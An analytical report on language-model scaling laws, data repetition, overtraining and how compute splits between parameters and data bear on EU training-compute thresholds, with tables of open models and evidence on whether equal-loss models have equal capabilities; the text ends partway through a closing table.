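The scaling law assumes that every training token is new. Repeated tokens also count toward training compute, so a developer that runs out of new text can increase its total by training on the same text again.

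The standard correction comes from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), and Lovelace and colleagues explain how it works. It replaces D with a smaller, effective amount of data:

effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R* a fitted constant. The first repeats count almost as much as fresh data, later ones count for less, and the effective amount of data never exceeds U × (1 + R*). *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the 2023 results as showing that up to about four passes are almost as good as fresh data, that meaningful gains continue to about 16 passes, and that gains end at about 40.

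Under this formula, repeating data eventually stops helping but never hurts. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters, on up to 16 passes over the data, and found that loss rises again after enough repeats because the model begins to fit the particular text it has seen. They keep the original law and add a penalty, whose simplest version is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats (R) and with the size of the model relative to the unique data (N/U).

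They also tested what each law recommends, by training the recommended models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the results were:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original law, repeats counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Added penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

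Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the first and last models differ by 0.14 in loss at the same total compute and with the same text. This difference is twice the predicted gap between the two invented models.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens by training comparison models on fresh data and working out how many fresh tokens would have produced the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after approximately 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, a number that depends mostly on D/N, the tokens per parameter. This is about five passes at 17 tokens per parameter and eight at 100. In about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check, the loss was higher than after a single pass over the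 same text.

With the unique data fixed, their fitted law predicts that more compute eventually makes the model worse. For half a billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Within the range they tested, using more compute than that raises the loss, however it is split. M has no upper limit in this case, since a developer can keep adding operations without improving the model. The limit in one direction still holds, because the extra compute can only make the total a worse guide to the model. The two studies differ on how a developer should respond to scarce data. Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer passes once compute is plentiful, while Chai and Xiong's best model grows in both size and passes until the loss stops improving.

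The Commission's Model G is above the regulatory threshold of 10^23 FLOP only because it went through its data 164 times. If the gains ended at 40 passes, the useful part of that compute would be about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold. The 40-pass figure comes from other models and can vary with the training method. Strong weight decay, a technique that keeps parameters small, cut the penalty Lovelace and colleagues measured by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly masking parts of the input was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. But all of these studies stop far short of 164 passes.

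*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) offers a law that covers both situations by separating unique tokens from total tokens and adding an overfitting term that grows with model size. The law had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests across language, images and physics simulation. Under this law, any finite body of text has a best model size, and a larger model performs worse even with unlimited compute.

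### Where the formula is extrapolated

The largest run used to refit the constants took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The EU's lower threshold is about eight times that, its systemic-risk threshold about 770 times and the American threshold about 7,700 times, so every figure here for 10^25 FLOP is a long extrapolation. Chinchilla, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, is the one well-known test between those runs and the systemic-risk threshold. It confirmed that Gopher had too many parameters for its training compute, but not that the constants are accurate.

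The formula also extrapolates beyond the splits that were tested. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokens-per-parameter ratios that 24 published fits covered. The Chinchilla runs ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, and the refit dropped the five runs with the lowest ratios. If the best ratio is 17, then 341 corresponds to k = 4.5. M(3) is therefore inside the tested range, but M(10) and M(30) are outside it, as are the rows of the equal-loss table with 1,220 and 6,000 tokens per parameter.

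Kricheli and colleagues also show why it helps to fit a scaling law to runs with different ratios of tokens to parameters. If every run has the same ratio, size and data rise together and the fit cannot separate their effects. It can forecast larger models with that ratio but not models with a different one. The researchers trained about 1,900 small models, and fits from varied ratios beat fits from fixed ratios in 97% of comparisons. By their test, 13 of the 24 published designs cover too narrow a range to separate the two effects well. A developer's own scaling law may have the same weakness if the developer always trains at one ratio.

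Even with good coverage, a lot of doubt remains at large scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla set, for alternative constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the fits to 300 times the largest run, at 20 tokens per parameter. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example where they could prove that two fits were within 1% of the best possible, the two still differed 75-fold.

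M(k) is less affected by this problem than a forecast of loss, because it compares two splits of the same total and depends only on the exponents and k, not on the constants A, B and E. But k depends on the best split, which is also uncertain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data with more flexible methods and finds that the old formula fits relatively poorly, though the formula and the flexible methods give fairly similar best splits. This agreement is somewhat reassuring within the range of the data, but at 10^26 FLOP and above, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

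Suppose a developer declares a total of 10^26 FLOP for a model trained on 400 tokens per parameter. If the best ratio is 40, k is 3.2 and the total overstates the model's effective compute by a factor of 1.6. If the best ratio is 4, k is 10 and the factor is 5.4, or 17 with SK-Grid's exponents.

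## How developers split compute in practice

Few commercial language models are near the compute-optimal split between parameters and training data. Small models are furthest from it, because developers train them on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. The example models in the EU guidelines are extreme cases.

### The Commission's reference models

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, and uses these estimates to justify the 10^23 FLOP threshold. The table adds each model's tokens per parameter and the excess loss predicted by the refitted scaling law. Around 10^23 FLOP, the best ratio under that law is about 19 tokens per parameter.

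| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 870 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 0.28 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | Not given | – | About 10^23 | – |
| C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.45 |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 11,700 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 0.34 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,200 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 0.32 |
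| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 4,800 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 0.29 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 3,800 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.29 to 0.49 |
| H | 1 billion | Not given | – | 6.5 × 10^23 | – |

The Commission calculated the compute totals for Models B and H from chip-hours, so it gives no token counts for them. If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, it trained on about 7,300 tokens per parameter. Model G trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so it saw only 23 different tokens per parameter. Its predicted excess loss is 0.29 if every repeat was as useful as new text and 0.49 if the repeats added nothing.

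Model A is below the threshold and Model C is above it, although Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters and the law predicts that Model A is much better at predicting text. Model A's predicted excess loss is 0.27, of which 0.22 comes from its limited size and 0.05 from its limited data. Model C's is 0.45, of which 0.43 comes from size and 0.02 from data, so even with unlimited data its excess loss would be higher than Model A's. Model A's compute-optimal equivalent is 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP and Model C's is 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Model A is the only language model in the annex below the threshold, yet it has the lowest loss of the six models in the table with a predicted loss.

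Model C's developer could also have stayed just under the 10^23 FLOP threshold by leaving out a little over 8 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens, which would have raised the predicted loss by only about 0.002.

The annex doesn't describe training recipes, and Model C may have had a better one. That recipe would have to be worth about 14 times as much compute to close the gap, which is a lot, though a small model that learned from a strong teacher might achieve that. The scaling law is also being applied well outside its tested range, since the runs used to fit it had at most 341 tokens per parameter. That mainly affects the data terms, which are small for both models. The ranking depends on the size terms, and both models are within the range of sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

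The Commission's choice of reference models affected its threshold. Its consultation draft included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It later dropped them as unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them only for research, and changed the threshold. Under the refitted law, training a one-billion-parameter model at the best split between parameters and data would take only about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the threshold. With 10^23 FLOP, a developer aiming for the lowest loss would train a model of about 29 billion parameters on 570 billion tokens. The Commission's link between 10^23 FLOP and one billion parameters therefore holds only because companies heavily overtrain small models.

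### Why developers overtrain small models

Meta has trained each generation of its small Llama models on more tokens per parameter. It trained the first 7-billion-parameter Llama on 1 trillion tokens, the Llama 2 version on 2 trillion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or about 140, 290 and 1,900 tokens per parameter. It trained Llama 3.1 405B on about as much text as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but that came to only 39 tokens per parameter, fairly close to the split between parameters and data that makes the best use of training compute.

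The main reason is the cost of use, which a smaller model keeps down for as long as it is in service. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, first presented in 2023, researchers at the company Databricks fixed the loss they wanted and looked for the model with the lowest lifetime compute:

lifetime compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed for users

Suppose that a developer wants a predicted loss of 1.912, the lowest that 10^25 FLOP can reach, and expects users to run 100 trillion tokens through the model. That is about 140 billion tokens a day for two years. With the refitted constants, the options include:

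| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training (FLOP) | Use (FLOP) | Lifetime total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 17 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 156 billion | 13.5 trillion | 86 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 119 billion | 24 trillion | 200 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 78 billion | 95 trillion | 1,220 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 |

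The model with 119 billion parameters has the lowest lifetime compute total, 44% below that of the model with the best split for training alone, but its developer would declare 1.7 times as much training compute for the same predicted loss. The 156-billion-parameter model makes up for its extra training compute after only about 8 trillion tokens of use.

Prices push developers further in the same direction. A model generates text one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. The Databricks researchers assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when generating text. They worked out the best replacement for a model with 30 billion parameters and 1.56 trillion training tokens that would process 5 trillion tokens in use:

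| Goal | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss for the training compute | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 52 |
| Lowest lifetime compute | 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 200 |
| Lowest lifetime cost in dollars | 8.58 billion | 12.1 trillion | 1,400 |

They estimate the saving in the last row at 58% of lifetime cost. These ratios are probably too high, because the researchers used Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which overstate the value of extra data. But the direction is well supported, because they also trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found that loss was still falling at the highest ratios they tried. Only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, and it reached 10,000.

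Spending more compute on each answer strengthens the case for small models. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and keep an attempt that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one success in 27 attempts. A model 13 times larger that succeeds 30% of the time can make only two attempts with the same compute, which gives it a 51% chance.

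*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models the same training compute and the same compute for answers. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of problems with about 27 attempts at each. The best conventionally trained model had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3% with about two attempts at each. The small model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and the larger one about 21. Overtrained models won on all eight tasks, and kept their lead on the three tasks where the researchers also tried fine-tuning.

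All of these models had fewer than a billion parameters, and both kinds nearly always failed on some tasks, scoring 0.14% and 0.07% on one science quiz. The method also requires a way to recognise a correct answer. Roberts and colleagues cite earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, which is a reason to limit overtraining.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar pattern in much larger models. It describes a Pro model with 49 billion active parameters and a Flash model with 13 billion, trained on nearly the same number of tokens. When Flash is allowed more reasoning before it answers, it comes close to Pro on reasoning tests, but it still does worse on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks.

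Developers sometimes limit a model's size to fit the device it will run on. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence designed the smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), with 0.9 billion parameters, for phones and other devices with little memory. A developer who cannot add parameters can use extra compute mainly by training on more data.

### When text runs short

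Scarce data pushes developers towards larger models. Once a developer has used all its good text, it can use more compute only by repeating the text, generating synthetic text or adding parameters. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, adding parameters worked better than repeating text.

How soon text becomes scarce depends on how a developer splits compute between parameters and data. Under the refitted scaling law, a developer using the best split would need 22 trillion tokens only at about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, for a dense model with 1.4 trillion parameters. A developer that wants 3,000 tokens per parameter would need as many tokens for a model with about 7 billion parameters, at less than 10^24 FLOP. Overtraining therefore makes text scarce at much lower compute totals.

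Developers can also make more text. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training, and trained four of its six models on the same 22-trillion-token mixture. The Korean company SK Telecom, by contrast, had more text than it could use. According to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it had about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens, but with 512 Nvidia B200 chips for approximately 70 days, it could train on only about 8.2 trillion. It chose the text the model would learn most from and saved the hardest material for the later stages.

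### Open models of 2025 and 2026

Several developers publish enough to calculate the split. The figures below come from the reports on K2-Horizon, A.X K2 and DeepSeek-V4, from Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) and from Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The figures for Nemotron 3 Nano are second-hand, from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), as is the token count for Olmo 3 7B, from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Compute is calculated as six times active parameters times pre-training tokens, excluding attention and later training stages.

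| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dense* | | | | | | |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 5.0 | 5,700 | 5,700 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 21.9 | 5,800 | 5,800 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 6.9 | 6.9 | 21.9 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 9.1 × 10^23 |
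| Olmo 3 7B | 7 | 7 | 5.9 | 850 | 850 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 | 32 | 21.9 | 680 | 680 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| *Mixture of experts* | | | | | | |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 32 | 3.5 | 25 | 7,100 | 790 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 36 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 4,700 | 610 | 6.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2,500 | 110 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 121 | 12 | 25 | 2,100 | 210 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
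| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 670 | 21 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 376 | 24 | 15.1 | 640 | 40 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 15.5 | 480 | 16 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| A.X K2 | 688 | 33 | 8.2 | 250 | 12 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Every model here has far more tokens per active parameter than the best ratio for dense models. The four largest mixture-of-experts models have between 12 and 40 tokens per total parameter, which is close to that ratio. This may be a coincidence, since nobody seems to have worked out the best ratio of tokens to either active or total parameters for such models.

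The K2-Horizon family shows that compute can be a poor way to rank models, even when they come from the same developer. Its largest model, the 375B, took half as much pre-training compute as the dense 32B model. The 36B mixture-of-experts model took about a seventh as much as the 32B, on the same data, and the K2 Team reports that it matches the 32B or is within a few points of it on every benchmark. The 36B also has two changes to its attention layers, so its mixture-of-experts design may not fully explain this result.

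The K2 Team's parameter counts leave out the embedding table and the output layer. Including them, as the Commission's definition does, raises the 3.7B model's count to 5.06 billion parameters and its total compute from 5.0 × 10^23 to 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Neither total is near a threshold, but the choice of convention changes the result by about a third.

SK Telecom says it prioritized fast inference over "strictly compute-optimal training". Compared with its previous model, it raised the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 256 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion. The Chinese company Z.ai made a similar but larger change between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, increasing total parameters from 355 billion to 744 billion but active parameters only from 32 billion to 40 billion (*GLM-5*, 2026). Extra experts can lower a model's loss without adding to its training compute.

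By the simple formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Two trillion more training tokens or a small correction for attention would put it over the threshold, and the Commission also counts post-training toward the cumulative total. Newer models would reach the threshold after fewer tokens. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters, and a model that size reaches 10^25 FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. A model the size of Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 55 billion active parameters, reaches it after about 30 trillion.

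### What the leading closed developers withhold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the number of total parameters, active parameters or training tokens for their leading models, so outsiders cannot calculate how compute was split between parameters and data, or use the architecture to check a total compute figure.

Researchers have tried to infer parameter counts that developers don't publish. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's parameters from how many facts it can recall, but lists no actual count for models such as Claude Opus 4.1. Where the actual count is public, the estimates vary in accuracy. For several of Moonshot's Kimi models, they are between 0.7 and 1.4 times the real figure, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is 1.5 trillion, which is 5.4 times the real figure.

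Even a perfect estimate of this kind would give a model's total parameters, but training compute depends on the active ones. The mixture-of-experts models in the table have between 8 and 33 total parameters for each active one, and their developers trained them on between 8 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. A closed model known to have a trillion total parameters could have taken between about 1.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, if its parameter ratio and token count fell within the same ranges.

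## Whether models with equal loss have equal capabilities

The compute-optimal equivalent treats two models with the same loss as equally good. For example, the equal-loss table includes one model with 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion training tokens and another with 78 billion parameters and 95 trillion tokens, both with a predicted loss of 1.912. If the two models also did equally well on every test, a regulator who knew the loss could ignore the split between parameters and data. They would probably do equally well on many tests but not on tests of obscure facts, and for some abilities neither loss nor size predicts performance well.

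Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, while a test question depends on only a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand completes an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened. A model that has learned these facts gives the right token a probability of 90%, a loss of 0.1, and a model that has not learned them gives it 0.7%, a loss of 5. This raises the second model's average loss by only 0.005, which it could offset by predicting ordinary prose very slightly better.

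### From loss to benchmark scores

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), an early attempt to connect loss with test results, fitted a power law from perplexity to the average error rate on a set of tests. It used 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three mixtures of data. The paper then used the law to predict the results of two larger runs from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. One run was heavily overtrained, with 640 tokens per parameter, and the other was compute-optimal, with 20, so a single law covered both. But the law predicts an average, and two models with the same average can have different strengths.

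Similarly, Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with scores aggregated over many tasks, citing a 2024 study by Owen among others. They say the correlation is good enough to forecast benchmark results, but that compute does not reliably predict performance on a single task.

The most direct test of whether models with equal loss have equal capabilities comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, using the same text, tokeniser and architecture for each. They then tested saved copies from throughout each run on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. On each benchmark, all three models followed the same curve of score against loss. A small model late in its training did about as well as a larger one that had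 reached the same loss much earlier.

Two models with equal loss can take very different amounts of compute to train. Under the refitted scaling law, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 6 billion parameters trained on about 140 billion tokens, but takes more than five times the compute.

Unfinished learning-rate schedules had misled Kaplan and colleagues, so Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each to the end of its own schedule on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These results also largely fell on shared curves of performance against loss. Most of the published results for Meta's first Llama models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters, did too. The largest Llama model was an exception during the first tenth of its training, when it did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

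On some benchmarks, scores improve only after loss falls below a threshold. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. The threshold was the same for all three model sizes. It also appeared when the researchers scored MMLU by the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong, so the marking scheme did not create it.

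This is good evidence that the split between data and parameters matters little to ordinary benchmark scores once loss is known, but only for models that share a recipe and have had no fine-tuning. It also covers only losses that both small and large models can reach, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model can never reach the losses a much larger model reaches late in training.

Earlier experiments had suggested otherwise. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models with 2 million to 730 million parameters on artificial text whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. Once the models had practically reached that minimum, they had the same loss but were not equally useful for new tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and models kept improving with further training after their loss had stopped falling. Changing the training method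 could also produce a worse model with the same loss.

These two results are compatible because the models in the later study were still well above their minimum loss. Liu and colleagues could not reach the minimum with real text and offered their findings as a guide to models that might reach it. Under the refitted law, the best model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a loss only 0.095 above the minimum, so the gap Liu and colleagues described could matter more for today's largest models than for the ones Du and colleagues tested.

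### Stored facts

A model can work out the answer to a sum it has never seen, but to give the year a particular bridge opened, it has to have stored that year in its parameters. The number of parameters should therefore limit how many such facts it can hold.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can memorise by training models on random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits of information. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. They calculated how many bits each trained model saved in encoding its training data, and enlarged the data set until the saving stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, with individual models ranging from 2.9 to 3.9 in 16-bit training. Training may not find the best possible parameters,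 so these figures are lower bounds on capacity.

The estimated capacity per parameter depends on the method. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimated about 2 bits using artificial collections of facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 using random labels. In both sets of random-data experiments, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the ratio between two models' capacities is more reliable than either model's total.

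At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 312-billion-parameter model in the equal-loss table could hold about 140 gigabytes of memorised information, and the 78-billion-parameter model about 35. The smaller model is also trained on 18 times as much text, so it has only 0.003 bits of capacity per training token, compared with 0.2 for the larger one. Morris and colleagues found that when real text exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less about individual passages and relies more on general patterns.

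Outsiders find it harder to tell whether a passage was in the training data when a model is trained on more data per parameter. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a standard detection method scored 96% with 19 million short training sequences and 55% with 171 million, where guessing scores 50%. Morris and colleagues predict that the method fails for the average passage at the ratios now common, above 100 tokens per parameter.

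Tests of real models also link recall to size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) asked models about scholarly references. Accuracy depended on a combination of parameter count and how well the training data covered the topic. The paper fitted this relationship on 16 dense models and extended it to 38 models of all kinds. Larger models improved mostly on less-cited work.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, covers more models. Across 93 open models, scores on its 1,400 factual questions were about 16 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters, which are used to calculate training compute, explained 41%.

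Two features of the design weaken this evidence. Li sorted the questions by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and discarded questions that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed. This selection produces some of the correlation with size. Li also did not hold loss constant, and larger models usually have lower loss.

The trend over time is stronger evidence that more training tokens and better recipes add few facts to a model of a given size. Developers have trained small models on more tokens with each generation, and their recipes have improved. Yet among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the factual score at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Scores on SimpleQA, a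 factual test that Li did not write, were as flat as those on Li's own test, though only ten models were compared.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, also found the flat trend after controlling for the developer and the model family. It found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, and that Li's scoring had greatly inflated the estimated sizes of closed models. Li has since changed the scoring and removed 89 questions.

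Li's size effect still conflicts with the results of Du and colleagues. On one of their benchmarks, TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, models with equal loss did equally well whatever their size. Perhaps TriviaQA's facts are common enough for small models to memorize. Or perhaps loss within a single body of text reflects how many facts a model has memorized, and much of Li's size effect is really an effect of loss. Training models of different sizes to the same loss and then testing them on obscure facts would settle this, but neither study did so.

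Even at a fixed size, recall varies with which facts the training text repeats. Li's models identified the names of prominent places and institutions 73% of the time but their founding or opening dates only 47% of the time, probably because most documents that mention a famous bridge leave out the year it opened. Post-training also changes the score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, against 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one of the harder groups of questions, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the older model.

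### Fine-tuning after long pre-training

Most people use a model only after fine-tuning, and two models that are equal before it may not be equal afterwards. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pre-training and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pre-training always performed better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, even though its pre-training had taken 30% more compute. It was roughly level with a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion.

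The researchers did not see this decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model may have had too few tokens per parameter to show it. It reached about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model's decline began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, a seven-billion-parameter model would need around 17 trillion tokens to show it. Some recent small models, including K2-Horizon's 3.7B and 7B, were trained on well over 2,500 tokens per parameter.

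To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch and added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more tokens. Fine-tuning, which also changes the parameters, had a similar effect. Smaller fine-tuning steps limited the damage, but the model sometimes learned the new task less well.

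Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the problem to developers lowering the learning rate, and with it the size of each parameter change, towards the end of pre-training. They measured how much a model's predictions changed when they slightly changed its parameters. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the developers began to lower it. The amount the model forgot in fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

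This matters for OLMo-1B because its checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so those trained on more tokens also had lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this confound. Their small models avoid it because each finished its own schedule at a learning rate of zero, and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effects of training length and learning rate are hard to separate completely. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of one to three billion parameters and do not claim to have proved causation.

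Their work also gives a clear example of models with equal loss but different abilities. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared the versions when they had the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Versions trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, although they had the same starting parameters, size and fine-tuning loss.

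### Running a model in low precision

Developers often make a finished model cheaper to run by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. Rounding changes each parameter slightly, so it should harm noise-sensitive models more. The evidence for this is indirect. Springer and colleagues tested noise but not rounding, and Rofin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that rounding errors grow when the learning rate falls during pre-training.

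The capacity experiments suggest that rounding a model's parameters would damage its memorised facts first. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision stored nothing. But a parameter rounded to 2 bits cannot hold 3.5 bits, so a model filled to capacity would lose at least 40% of what it had memorised. Morris and colleagues note that models rounded to fewer than 2 bits per parameter still keep much of their usefulness, so general skills may survive rounding that destroys stored facts. A small, heavily overtrained model has less spare capacity and might lose more, but none of these studies tested that.

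### Reasoning

*Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) proposed a minimum size for reasoning. It compared public models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Models with more than 1.6 billion parameters did much better than models with fewer than 1.5 billion, except in the OpenELM family. The gap for proof by contradiction was also between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters, but for reasoning by cases it was between 774 million and 1.1 billion.

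The models came from different developers and had different training data, so size is confounded with recipe, and the narrow gaps may partly reflect which sizes developers happened to release. Du and colleagues kept the recipe constant and found that the threshold for mathematical word problems was a loss of 2.2, both for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and for much larger ones. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) also contradicts the idea of a universal minimum size. It studies models that combine facts from a network of linked facts without writing out the steps, and shows that the best model size grows in proportion to the network's complexity. Models larger than that size did worse on new examples.

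Post-training can greatly improve a model's reasoning while barely changing the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an eight-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters. On harder mathematics tests, they got 90% of the usual improvement by training a thousandth of the usual number of parameters. Fine-tuning on worked examples needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Such small changes can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, so most of the ability probably came from pre-training. The compute used was not tiny, though, because frozen parameters still add operations.

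*RL of Thoughts* (2025) left the language models unchanged and used a separate network with fewer than 3,000 parameters to steer how they worked through each problem. This brought several small models close to models about ten times their size on reasoning tests, even though the small models' loss was the same with and without the extra network. The tenfold figure is approximate because the size used for one of the small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, is an outside estimate.

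Additional reasoning helps less on questions that test stored facts. Across 30 pairs of models in Li's study, letting a model reason before answering raised the factual score by an average of 2.3 points and made almost no difference on the most obscure questions. DeepSeek-V4's smaller model showed the same pattern.

### Which measure predicts which ability

| Ability | Best predictor | Main reason for doubt |
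|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark scores before fine-tuning, within one recipe | Loss | Mostly tested on models with up to 32 billion parameters |
| Recall of common facts | Loss | Parameter count predicts it too, and the studies disagree on whether size adds anything |
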